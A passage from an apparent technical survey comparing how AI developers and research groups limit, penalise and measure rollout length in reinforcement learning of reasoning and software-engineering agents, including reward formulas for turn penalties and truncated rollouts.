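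Moonshot tested Toggle on K2 Thinking. Toggle shortened the model's output by 25–30% on average across the benchmarks, with little effect on performance, and the model repeated fewer checks and mechanical calculations. When Moonshot trained the model with Toggle on only mathematics and programming, its answers also became shorter on tests of science and general knowledge. These results come from evaluations; during training, average length probably rose and fell with Toggle's phases, so a single figure for the whole run would be hard to interpret.

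K2.5's own answers in evaluation are also shorter than K2 Thinking's in most cases. The K2.5 report gives these average output lengths:

| Test | K2 Thinking (tokens) | K2.5 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 35,000 | 27,000 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 32,000 | 24,000 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 37,000 | 36,000 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25,000 | 18,000 |
| GPQA Diamond | 13,000 | 14,000 |
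| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions | 29,000 | 24,000 |

Averaged over the seven tests, K2.5's outputs were about 16% shorter than K2 Thinking's, and K2.5 scored higher on every test. The two models differ in many ways besides Toggle, so Toggle may not be responsible for all of the reduction.

Moonshot ran most of these evaluations with a context of 256,000 tokens. Late in pre-training, it had raised the length of the training texts from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens. The description of Toggle does not give the "maximum token limit" of its unrestricted phase, and neither the evaluation context nor the pre-training length is that limit.

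### Critical steps in K2.5's agent swarm

K2.5 can also divide a task among several agents. An orchestrator breaks the task into parts and creates sub-agents to work on them at the same time. Moonshot calls this an agent swarm, and it makes rollout length harder to define.

Moonshot limits these rollouts by counting critical steps, the steps on the longest path from start to finish. It divides an episode into stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool or launches a group of sub-agents:

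critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose the orchestrator makes one search, launches three sub-agents that take 12, 20 and 8 steps, and then runs one final check. The search and the check each count as one critical step, and the middle stage counts as 21, one for the launch and 20 for the longest sub-agent. The rollout therefore has 23 critical steps, although the agents take 43 steps in total. Ten sub-agents taking 20 steps each would raise the total to 203 but leave the critical steps at 23. A limit on critical steps thus restricts a rollout's duration much more than its token use.

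The measure rewards useful division of work. A single agent that needed about 40 steps for the same task would fail under a limit of 30, while the swarm would finish in fewer than 30. Moonshot therefore chose training tasks, including broad searches and work on large collections of files, that are hard to complete one step at a time within fixed budgets for reasoning steps and tool calls. Training thus involved some kind of step limit, but the limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps associated with K2.5 are evaluation settings.

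Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training system treats their results like the output of any other tool. Moonshot did this because whether the final answer is right does not show how well each sub-agent did. A swarm rollout could therefore contain hundreds of steps of model-written text, with the model trained only on the small part that the orchestrator wrote. Anyone counting generated tokens would have to specify which agents the count includes.

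Early in training, Moonshot also rewarded the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, to keep it from doing everything alone, and for the share of subtasks they completed, to keep it from creating many sub-agents with no useful work to do. Moonshot gradually reduced both rewards to zero. Parallel work increased during training, so the total number of steps per rollout may have grown even where the number of critical steps did not.

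*How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* points out that a swarm also helps manage context, because each sub-agent has its own context and the orchestrator need not hold everything they read. The evaluation results are consistent with this. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent that kept its full history, 74.9% when it could discard history, and 78.4% as a swarm. On a test of broad searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

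### Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. The abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists "million-token agentic RL with persistent rollout and sandbox states" among the advances in infrastructure. This is direct evidence that Moonshot ran reinforcement learning at a scale of a million tokens, rather than only extending the context window during pre-training.

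The phrase most likely means that a rollout's context could grow to about a million tokens. A review of the report, also titled *Kimi K3*, describes agentic RL at a context length of one million tokens. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* mentions a "1M-token training context", which is weaker support because the term could refer to pre-training. Diogenes and Oratis explain in their study notes, *Kimi K3*, that Moonshot raised the context length from 8,000 to a million tokens in four stages of pre-training.

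The million-token limit is almost eight times k1.5's window, but typical rollouts may have grown by much more or much less. Neither the abstract nor the launch announcement gives the average length, number of turns or duration of training rollouts.

The "persistent" states extend the idea behind partial rollouts to agents. To pause a k1.5 rollout, the system only had to save text. An agent also changes files, installs software and starts programs in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and the system has to restore all of this when the rollout resumes. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that saving a sandbox's state takes 133 milliseconds and restoring it takes 49 milliseconds. Pausing and resuming a rollout 100 times would take only about 18 seconds, so interruptions add little time even to very long rollouts.

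The same article reports that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes. This number covers training and evaluation, and a rollout may use several sandboxes or none, so it cannot be converted into a number of rollouts.

K3 probably had no single typical rollout length. Moonshot trained nine specialist models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort (low, high and max). It then trained one model to reproduce the behaviour of all nine. The low-effort general model would normally produce far shorter rollouts than the max-effort coding model, and an average over all nine would depend on how much training each received.

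The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), adds that training particularly emphasized long and difficult tasks. It also says that K3's earlier reasoning stayed in the context during training, whereas some systems delete reasoning after each turn. Keeping the reasoning fills the context faster. In the 50-turn example from the first section, the final context held 84,000 tokens. If 300 of the 400 tokens the agent wrote in each turn were reasoning, and the software deleted them, the final context would hold about 69,000 tokens.

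The announcement's more striking numbers come from tests and demonstrations. Moonshot gave K3 and competing models up to 24 hours each to speed up low-level code for graphics processors. In a single 48-hour run, K3 designed a small chip. K3 also made more than 2,800 web searches and page requests and over 1,100 data requests from the terminal for an interactive report on the chip industry. On MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, every model was limited to 100 turns. On BrowseComp, K3 scored 91.2% when the software condensed its history at 300,000 tokens and 90.4% when it kept everything in a million-token window. The small difference suggests K3 can work effectively in a very long context. The 300,000-token threshold and the 24-hour limit are both test settings.

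## Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek's agentic models

Three other Chinese developers of large open-weight models, Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM) and DeepSeek, also train agents with reinforcement learning. Their reports give many details about the training tasks and the systems that run them, but few rollout lengths. They more often give the number of environments or the model's maximum context length.

In the tables below, "not disclosed" means that the developer's account of reinforcement learning gives no figure.

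### Qwen3 and Qwen3-Coder

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes reasoning RL on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. In 170 training steps, the largest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. Alibaba had already fine-tuned the model on long worked solutions, so the model probably wrote long answers from the start of RL. This may help explain why it needed so few steps. The report mentions large batches and many attempts per problem but gives neither number. It also gives no length limit for training, so readers can't estimate how many tokens the model generated.

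The output limits in the Qwen3 report, 32,768 tokens for most benchmarks and 38,912 for AIME, are test settings. Qwen3's "thinking budget" also applies after training. When the reasoning reaches a length chosen by the user, the software stops it and inserts an instruction to answer. Alibaba did not train the model specifically for this. Moonshot, by contrast, used budgets during K2.5's training to determine which answers earned a reward.

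A later stage of Qwen3's reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, including tool use over several turns. The Qwen3 Technical Report doesn't give the number of turns in these rollouts.

Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder, a model for programming agents, in July 2025. Its announcement describes "long-horizon" reinforcement learning on software tasks and a system that ran 20,000 environments in parallel, but gives no limit on the tokens, turns or time in each rollout. The model supports a context of 256,000 tokens, or a million with an extension method, but these figures are not training limits.

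In the announcement's test results, Qwen3-Coder solved 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 100 turns and 69.6% with a limit of 500. The first score is about 96% of the second, so most of the issues the model could solve probably took fewer than 100 turns. Training rollouts may have been longer, because training also includes failed attempts and may include harder tasks.

| Model | Token limit | Turns or tool calls | Time limit | Realised length |
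|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, reasoning RL | Not disclosed | One answer | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Qwen3, tool use | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Qwen3-Coder | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Other teams at Alibaba describe their agents, Tongyi DeepResearch and ROME, in separate reports.

### GLM-4.5

Z.ai's report *GLM-4.5* (2025) gives a limit of 64,000 tokens per answer for reasoning RL. Z.ai used this limit from the start instead of raising it in stages. In experiments on a smaller model, staged limits had given worse results. Fine-tuning had already taught the model to write answers of up to 64,000 tokens, and training with lower limits made it lose this ability. Its answers became shorter, and a final stage at 64,000 tokens did not fully restore its performance.

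In Skywork-OR1's training, by contrast, a low first limit did little lasting harm. The two models may have differed in how much of their reasoning was unnecessary. A low limit does little harm if it mainly removes repetition, but a model limited to 8,000 tokens never earns a reward on a problem that needs 40,000. Z.ai's result also resembles the length overfitting that Moonshot found while working on K2.5.

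The 64,000-token limit applied to single answers. Z.ai also trained GLM-4.5 to search the web and fix software, but the report gives no comparable limit for those rollouts.

### GLM-5

For GLM-5's agentic training, Z.ai built more than 10,000 software environments from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. *GLM-5* (2026) also describes thousands of command-line tasks and a set of difficult search questions. The training system could run more than 1,000 rollouts at once.

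Z.ai chose search questions in a way that favoured long rollouts. It removed questions that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight attempts, and questions that an early agent solved "within a few steps". The remaining questions probably needed more searching than average, but the report gives no figure.

Z.ai ran rollouts and weight updates on separate processors, so that a slow rollout would not hold up training. As with Kimi k1.5's partial rollouts, several versions of the model could therefore write parts of one rollout. Z.ai recorded which versions wrote each rollout and discarded the rollout if

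w′ − w₀ > τ

where w′ is the current version, w₀ is the oldest version that wrote part of the rollout, and τ is a threshold.

This rule indirectly limits how long a rollout can take. If the system updated the model every 15 minutes and τ were 8, a rollout would become too old after nine updates, or a little over two hours, including any time it waits to be used. The number of tokens that can fit in that time depends on how fast the model generates them and how long its tools take. The report doesn't give the value of τ.

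Z.ai also excluded rollouts that failed because their environment crashed, and crashes are more likely in long rollouts. If each turn had a 0.1% chance of a crash, about 5% of 50-turn rollouts and 26% of 300-turn rollouts would crash. Both rules remove long rollouts more often than short ones, so the rollouts GLM-5 learned from were probably shorter on average than those it generated. Any average length would need to be labeled as covering either all generated rollouts or only those used for training.

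The report gives context lengths for other stages of training. Z.ai extended the context from 32,000 to 128,000 and then 200,000 tokens before post-training, and used a context of 202,752 tokens in fine-tuning. In tests on BrowseComp, GLM-5's accuracy fell substantially in very long contexts, such as those beyond 100,000 tokens. Keeping only the five most recent tool results raised the score from 55.3% to 62.0%. Z.ai then added a second rule that discarded the whole tool history when the context exceeded 32,000 tokens. Because of these resets, a run's total length can still be far greater than 32,000 tokens.

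| Model | Token limit | Turns or tool calls | Time limit | Realised length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5, reasoning RL | 64,000 output tokens | One answer | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| GLM-4.5, agentic RL | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| GLM-5, reasoning RL | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; some tasks use tools | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| GLM-5, agentic RL | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Indirect, through the age of the model version; value not disclosed | Not disclosed |

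### DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek's report on V3.2, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), counts about 85,000 agentic training tasks:

| Type of task | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 |
| Software engineering | 24,667 |
| Problem solving with a code interpreter | 5,908 |
| General tasks in 1,827 synthetic environments | 4,417 |

DeepSeek rewarded the model for completing these tasks and penalised length, but the report doesn't give the size of the penalty or any limit on tokens, turns or time.

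V3.2 kept its reasoning in context while it used tools but deleted it when a new user message arrived. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the deletion forced the model to work out its approach again after each message, so V4 keeps all its reasoning in conversations that involve tools. The change should make contexts longer, but only in tasks with several user messages. In search tests, V3.2 could discard its tool history when the context reached 80% of a 128,000-token window. V4 used the same strategy on BrowseComp.

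DeepSeek trained separate V4 specialists for different domains and for three levels of reasoning: Non-think, High and Max. Each level had its own length penalty and context window during reinforcement learning, with longer windows and weaker penalties for Max. The report doesn't give the window lengths or penalty values.

The report does give context windows for testing, which were 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens for the three levels. Training may have used similar windows, but the report does not link the two. In tests of coding and search agents, V4 was allowed up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context. An agent would reach both limits together if each step added about 1,024 tokens. At 1,600 tokens per step, as in the first section's example, it would run out of context after about 317 steps unless it discarded some of its history.

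DeepSeek then used on-policy distillation to train a single model to imitate more than ten specialists. The model generates its own rollouts and learns from the probabilities the specialists assign to each possible next token. V4 therefore had at least two sets of training rollouts, and their average lengths may have differed.

DeepSeek adapted its systems to run both kinds of training on sequences of a million tokens. This shows that it prepared for very long rollouts, but not how often they occurred.

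Long rollouts are also more likely to be interrupted, because DeepSeek's scheduler can stop any job to free processors for another. The system saves each token as the model writes it, so an interrupted rollout can continue from where it stopped. Restarting interrupted rollouts from the beginning would favour short ones. Suppose half of all rollouts need 10 minutes, half need 60, and interruptions arrive at random, once an hour on average. About 85% of short rollouts and 37% of long ones would finish without interruption. If the system replaced each interrupted rollout with a new attempt that was equally likely to be short or long, about 70% of finished rollouts would be short.

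### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek comes closer to giving a limit in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It trained the model on sequences of up to a million tokens, and a substantial share of both pre-training and post-training used very long sequences. Post-training also includes fine-tuning and distillation, so this does not establish that reinforcement learning rollouts reached a million tokens. According to the caption of a chart on reinforcement learning, extending the maximum context to a million tokens improved results on very long tasks. This maximum is most likely the training limit, but it could be the limit used in testing, since DeepSeek also tested coding agents with a million-token window.

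Like Z.ai, DeepSeek lets rollouts continue while the model is being updated. Short rollouts finish first and dominate the early batches, so DeepSeek can discard some of them. Z.ai discards the whole rollout when its text is too old, but DeepSeek excludes only the tokens that are too old, so the model can still learn from the later part of a long attempt. If an agent crashes its own environment, DeepSeek counts the rollout as a failure.

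V4.1-Flash has a reasoning effort setting, b, from 1 to 100. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a length penalty that depends on this setting:

penalty = −min(C, k(b) × ℓ / L)

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length, C is the maximum deduction and b_min is the lowest effort level used in training. The constant k₀ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and τ, unrelated to Z.ai's threshold, sets how quickly the penalty weakens as effort rises.

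The report gives no values for these constants, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose DeepSeek trained at effort levels of 25, 50, 75 and 100, with τ = 25, k₀ = 0.4, L = 20,000 and C = 1. The penalty for a rollout with 20,000 reasoning tokens would be 0.40 at effort 25 but only 0.02 at effort 100. The algorithm compares rollouts only with others at the same effort level. Tool results do not count towards ℓ, so an agent can read a lot of text without any direct penalty.

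In tests, raising the effort level from 25 to 100 made the model write about 2.5 times as many tokens. The last increase, to 100, made agents' runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long but improved accuracy only slightly. Rollout lengths in training probably also varied with effort.

| Model | Token limit | Turns or tool calls | Time limit | Realised length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
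| V4 | Differs by reasoning level; values not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| V4.1-Flash | Probably a context of 1 million tokens | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### Sandbox lifetimes at DeepSeek

DeepSeek's best evidence on duration comes from the platform that provides sandboxes for its models from V3.2 to V4.1. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long DSec sandboxes existed during one week in early 2026. The median lifetime was 17.4 minutes for 30,000 containers, which are lightweight sandboxes, and 15.5 minutes for 10,000 microVMs, which isolate the agent more strongly. The longest-lived 1% of each type lasted more than three hours.

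These lifetimes differ from rollout durations because they include setting up the environment, running the final tests and any idle time before the system removes the sandbox. DeepSeek also uses the platform to evaluate models and build new environments. Still, the figures suggest that many of its agentic rollouts last minutes or tens of minutes, and that some may last hours.

The number of turns is much harder to infer from these figures. About 90% of the sandboxes used no more than 5% of their requested processor capacity, because they are idle much of the time until the model takes its next action. 17.4 minutes would be enough for about 104 turns if each took 10 seconds, but only 17 if each took a minute.

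Huang and colleagues give no maximum duration for a rollout. Their sample code stops a sandbox after 300 seconds of idle time. An agent that sent a command every four minutes would never trigger this timeout, and 100 such turns would take more than six and a half hours.

### Inferring length from environments and context windows

GLM-5's 10,000 software environments and V3.2's 1,827 synthetic ones are distinct task settings, so they indicate variety, whereas Qwen3-Coder's 20,000 are copies running at the same time, so they indicate the training system's capacity. Neither kind of count is enough to estimate rollout length.

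The number running at once can help if the developer also publishes how often new ones start. In a steady system,

average number running = starts per minute × average lifetime in minutes

Alibaba's announcement doesn't give the rate at which Qwen3-Coder's 20,000 environments started, so each could have lasted 10 minutes or two hours. If all 20,000 were in use, 2,000 would start every minute at 10 minutes each, or about 167 at two hours each.

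DeepSeek's figures give a rough upper bound on average sandbox lifetime. One DSec unit starts about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, or roughly 2,080 a minute, and runs about 380,000 at once at its peak. If it ran at that peak all day, the average lifetime would be about three hours. The true average is probably much lower, since DeepSeek's jobs start sandboxes in large bursts.

A model's supported context window is also weak evidence of rollout length, because developers often extend the window before reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek, for example, raised V4's training length from 4,000 to a million tokens during pre-training. The window used during reinforcement learning is better evidence, but it limits the whole rollout only if the agent keeps its full history in context.

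A developer could publish the average number of turns per rollout without revealing much about its methods. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tencent paper on training software agents, reports 455,362 turns across 9,600 rollouts in one training run, an average of about 47 turns per rollout. The model spent an average of 5.6 seconds writing in each turn, or about four and a half minutes per rollout, excluding the time its tools took to run.

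## Open software-engineering agents

Universities and smaller companies have trained coding agents on open-weight models and published many of the settings that Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek left out. The agent typically receives a software repository and a description of a bug or missing feature, edits the code, and earns a reward if the repository's tests pass. Most of the projects report results on SWE-bench Verified, which makes their agents easier to compare with each other than with the large developers' models.

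### From one answer to many turns

Meta's SWE-RL, released in February 2025, was an early attempt to apply reinforcement learning to real software issues. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model wrote each complete patch in one pass. SWE-RL rollouts therefore resembled those in reasoning RL.

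SWE-RL built on Agentless, a fixed procedure that finds the fault, writes a repair and tests it. An agent instead decides which files to open and which commands to run, and changes its approach based on the output. It can also repeat steps without making progress, so developers usually limit turns as well as tokens.

Skill learned under Agentless does not automatically carry over to an agent loop. In *SKYRL-AGENT*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Kimi-Dev and SWE-Swiss, two models trained under Agentless, in a simple agent loop. Both struggled to follow the tool-calling instructions and scored well below their published results.

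### The Nebius study

Golubev and colleagues, most of them at the cloud company Nebius, trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to work over many turns. They started with 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 Python repositories and kept 7,249 after removing those with unclear descriptions, inconsistent test results over 50 runs, or solutions that changed more than seven files or at least 500 lines. The limit on solution size probably shortened rollouts.

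The original model often wrote commands in the wrong format, so the team fine-tuned it before reinforcement learning. They ran it ten times on each task and trained it on the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, leaving out turns with formatting errors. Reinforcement learning then had two stages, each with ten rollouts per task.

| Setting | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Context limit (tokens) | 65,000 | 131,000 |
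| Turn limit | 40 | 80 |
| Tasks available | 7,249 | 2,028 |
| Tasks per iteration | 300 | 100 |
| Rollouts per iteration | 3,000 | 1,000 |

Both stages allow about 1,630 tokens per turn, including tool output, so an agent that averaged more would run out of context before it ran out of turns. For stage 2, the team dropped tasks the agent had never solved and those it already solved about two-thirds of the time, so stage 2 had harder tasks as well as higher limits.

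The team tested the model after each step on SWE-bench Verified and on two monthly sets of newer tasks from SWE-rebench, which they had kept out of training. The scores are percentages of issues solved in a single attempt, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 11.4 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| After fine-tuning | 20.5 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
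| After stage 1 | 35.7 | 36.5 | 31.2 |
| After stage 2 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 31.7 |

Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning came in stage 1, when rollouts were limited to 40 turns. Doubling both limits added 3.3 points on SWE-benchVerified. On newer tasks, the May score fell by 1.5 points and the June score rose by 0.5, both within the margin of error.

Even the 3.3-point gain is hard to credit to longer training rollouts alone, because the team tested the stage 1 model with 65,000 tokens of context and the stage 2 model with 131,000. But progress had begun to level off by the end of stage 1, which suggests that continuing with the old settings would not have helped much.

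The study plots the average number of turns per attempt, which grew significantly in stage 2. These turns were counted during evaluation on a fixed sample of 50 SWE-bench Verified problems, so the harder training tasks did not directly cause the increase. The agent also ended more attempts by submitting a patch. It probably learned to work for longer, and the higher limits probably also let it finish attempts that would previously have been cut off.

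### What a turn penalty does to length

DAPO penalised long answers by the token. Golubev and colleagues adapted the idea to agents by counting turns. For a rollout of n turns, with a turn limit of N, they add this to the reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure:

- For n below 10, the penalty is 0.
- For n of 10 or more, it is (10 − n) / (N − 10).

A successful 25-turn rollout earns 1 − 15/30 = 0.5 in stage 1, where the limit is 40 turns, and 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79 in stage 2, where the limit is 80.

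| Turns in a successful rollout | Reward in stage 1 | Reward in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| 60 | Over the limit | 0.29 |
| 80 | Over the limit | 0.00 |

Nebius's penalty starts after a quarter of the permitted turns in stage 1 and an eighth in stage 2, much earlier than DAPO's, which applies only to the last fifth of the permitted length. It probably affected most successful rollouts, since *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that two other models took between 20 and 60 turns in most of their successful attempts at similar tasks.

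The penalty encourages the agent to stop early unless further work is likely to succeed. In stage 1, continuing from turn 20 to turn 40 reduces the reward by 0.67, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least 67 percentage points. In stage 2, the same 20 turns reduce the reward by 0.29. Raising the turn limit therefore allowed longer rollouts and reduced the penalty for each extra turn.

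The length penalty also changes how the agent learns from failure. In stage 1, a fix on the 40th turn earns 0, the same as giving up within ten turns. When all ten rollouts of a task fail, the agent learns nothing from them under plain GRPO, but with the penalty their rewards differ by length. Suppose five fail after 20 turns and five after 40. If the algorithm standardises the combined reward, as the study describes, the shorter failures get an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1, so the agent learns to fail in fewer turns on tasks that are too hard for it. The advantages are the same in both stages because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the difference in the penalty's slope.

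These incentives should shorten rollouts, but the average number of turns in evaluation grew in stage 2. The weaker penalty and the higher limit probably outweighed the remaining incentive to stop. The study reports no run without the penalty, so the size of the penalty's effect is unknown.

### DeepSWE, SkyRL-Agent and SWE-Master

Luo and colleagues released DeepSWE in July 2025. They trained it from Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 tasks from the R2E-Gym dataset, using reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning on demonstrations. They reported a score of 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

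Cao and colleagues trained SA-SWE-32B with their SkyRL-Agent software, using the same starting model and tasks as DeepSWE. SA-SWE-32B scored 39.4%, compared with 24.4% for the original model and 36.4% for DeepSWE in the same simple agent loop. Training took 4,601 H100 GPU-hours, about half of DeepSWE's 9,180. Cao and colleagues attribute the reduction to better scheduling of rollouts and to a code-search tool that helped the agent find the relevant files.

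Each training step used 64 tasks with eight rollouts each, for a total of 64,000 rollouts over 125 steps. Each rollout could last up to 50 turns and 32,000 tokens. The average rose during training from 18 turns to 25, half the turn limit. Few projects publish the actual lengths of their training rollouts.

SWE-Master, from Renmin University of China and the recruitment company BOSS Zhipin, allowed much longer rollouts. Song and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on successful attempts by MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6. They left out the 5% of successful attempts that exceeded 80,000 tokens or 100 turns, because these risked exhausting the processors' memory. During reinforcement learning, they allowed each rollout up to 108,000 tokens, 150 turns and 90 minutes.

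| Project | Token limit in training | Turn limit in training | Average turns in training | Limits in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, stage 1 | 65,000 | 40 | Reported only for evaluation | 65,000 tokens |
| Nebius, stage 2 | 131,000 | 80 | Reported only for evaluation | 131,000 tokens |
| SA-SWE-32B | 32,000 | 50 | 18, rising to 25 | 40,000 tokens; 100 turns |
| SWE-Master | 108,000 | 150 | Rose during training | 128,000 tokens; 150 turns |

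The turn limits can overstate how long the agents could work. SA-SWE-32B could complete 50 turns only if they averaged 640 tokens or less, including tool output and the reasoning that the software kept from earlier turns. Opening one long file could use several times that. Many of its rollouts probably ran out of tokens before reaching the turn limit, so doubling that limit alone might have changed little.

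SWE-Master's evaluation figures show how much measures of length can differ. After reinforcement learning, the model took an average of 111 turns per attempt at a SWE-bench Verified issue. It wrote only 32,500 tokens per attempt, which would have fitted within R1-Zero's original length limit, but it read about 5.55 million, or roughly 50,000 per turn. If the context grew steadily from a short prompt, it would have ended at about 100,000 tokens, close to the training limit of 108,000.

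Reinforcement learning made these attempts longer. The fine-tuned model averaged about 94 turns before this training. Afterwards, attempts most often ended after 120 to 140 turns, and the agent spent more turns running commands and editing files. Its score rose from 57.8% to 61.4%. When Song and colleagues raised the turn limit in evaluation from 25 to 150, the score improved substantially at first and levelled off beyond 125.

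Some of the added work seems to have been unnecessary. Song and colleagues later trained the agent to use a tool that jumps to a function's definition or lists every place that uses the function. The average fell to 92 turns with almost no change in score, though they caution that the extra training may account for part of the reduction. Even so, a poor search tool can make the same task take many more turns.

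Figures from two other projects are harder to compare. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives no token or turn limit for reinforcement learning, but reports that its agents executed about 70 actions per issue in evaluation. *SWE-MILE* (2026) reports an average of 47 turns per training rollout. This may partly reflect larger tasks, because Cui and colleagues train agents to write whole repositories as well as fix individual issues.

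### Whether to discard rollouts that hit the limit

Developers disagree about what the model should learn from a rollout that runs out of turns, tokens or time. DeepSWE's developers masked these rollouts, so they had no direct effect on the update. Song and colleagues report that the developers found this made training more stable. According to Golubev and colleagues, developers usually mask such rollouts to reduce noise in the reward, which was also the DAPO team's concern.

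SkyRL-Agent also masks truncated rollouts, for a related reason. Long rollouts are more likely to reach a limit, so treating all those that do as failures would teach the model to avoid taking many actions or reasoning at length. Cao and colleagues kept truncated rollouts in the group when calculating advantages and excluded them only from the update. The Skywork-OR1 team tested this intermediate option on reasoning models.

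Golubev and colleagues warn against masking rollouts that exceed the context limit, because in their training these often came from an agent that was stuck repeating itself. Discarding them removes the examples that would teach the agent to stop looping, so loops can become more common. In the Nebius study, an unsuccessful loop that ran to the turn limit instead earned −1, the lowest possible reward. Golubev and colleagues base their warning on what they observed during training and publish no measured comparison of runs with and without masking.

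Early in SWE-Master's reinforcement learning, about 20% of rollouts reached a limit, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests without submitting its work. Song and colleagues checked the unsubmitted code and found that 24.3% of these rollouts, or about one in 20 of all rollouts, had already solved the issue. Scoring them as failures punished successful repairs, and masking them meant that the agent learned nothing from them.

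Their solution was to submit the code automatically when a rollout reached a limit and to give it half the normal reward if it passed. Both SkyRL-Agent and SWE-Master calculate an attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other attempts in its group. In a group of four, the three approaches would give:

| Rollout | Truncation counts as failure | Truncated rollouts masked | Half reward for truncated successes |
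|---|---|---|---|
| Solved and submitted | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.83 |
| Wrong and submitted | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| Truncated, already solved | −0.33 | 0 | +0.17 |
| Truncated, unsolved | −0.33 | 0 | −0.50 |

Masking removes the penalty for both the truncated rollout that succeeded and the one stuck in a loop. It also makes the penalty for running out of turns smaller than the penalty for submitting a wrong answer, as happened when Skywork-OR1's developers masked truncated responses completely. SWE-Master's method runs the tests on both truncated rollouts, so it can distinguish the success from the loop.

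When Song and colleagues tried DeepSWE's masking on SWE-Master, the average reward declined until training collapsed. The reward rose steadily when they instead forced truncated rollouts to submit and gave half rewards to those that had solved the issue. This is the most direct evidence against masking, but the second run both learned from truncated rollouts and gave some of them partial credit. A third run that learned from truncated rollouts but scored them all as failures would help separate the two effects. Song and colleagues say that giving these rollouts zero reward lowered the average reward and eventually led to collapse, so partial credit may have mattered more than not masking.

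The half reward may also have encouraged SWE-Master to use most of its turns. A truncated success receives a positive advantage whenever the rest of its group averages less than 0.5, and the average reward at the start of training was 0.35. On a typical issue at that stage, training therefore reinforced rollouts that succeeded but ran to the limit, although submitting the same fix sooner received a higher reward.

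SA-SWE-32B's training went well with masking, so masking does not always cause collapse. Its limits were tighter, and more of its truncated rollouts may have been reasonable attempts that needed higher limits. Cao and colleagues also had the software send hints when a tool call failed or the agent was about to run out of turns or context. These hints could help an agent escape a loop without a negative reward. SWE-Master also gave its agent a count of the remaining turns, but masking still failed there.

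Song and colleagues attribute the difference from DeepSWE to the starting model and the data. DeepSWE began without fine-tuning and trained on relatively simple tasks, whereas SWE-Master had already learned from long demonstrations on more varied tasks. Masking probably makes more sense when the limit interrupts useful work than when it mainly stops loops. A developer could check which is happening by testing the unsubmitted code, as Song and colleagues did, and by reading a sample of the truncated rollouts.

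### Rewarding progress instead of counting turns

Han and colleagues, at the Chinese phone maker vivo, argue that a pass-or-fail reward lets rollouts become needlessly long. A successful attempt earns the same reward whether it takes 20 turns or 100, so training can reinforce repeated searches and redundant tests along with the useful work. The growth in SA-SWE-32B's and SWE-Master's rollouts is consistent with this argument, but also with Song and colleagues' view that their agent learned to explore and check its work more thoroughly. SWE-Master's higher score supports that view, but the new code-navigation tool saved turns, which suggests that some of the growth was waste.

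SWE-TRACE adds a score for how the agent worked. A model writes a list of criteria for each issue, such as which files should be relevant, what kind of edit is needed and how many steps are reasonable. A second model then gives the finished rollout a score s between 0 and 1. The reward is:

- (1 − γ) × s if the tests fail
- γ + (1 − γ) × s if they pass

γ is a constant between 0.5 and 1, so every success, however long it takes, earns more than every failure. If γ were 0.75, for example, an inefficient success with s = 0.2 would earn 0.80, while a well-organised failure with s = 0.9 would earn 0.225. Under Nebius's stage 1 penalty, by contrast, a success after 40 turns earns no more than a quick failure.

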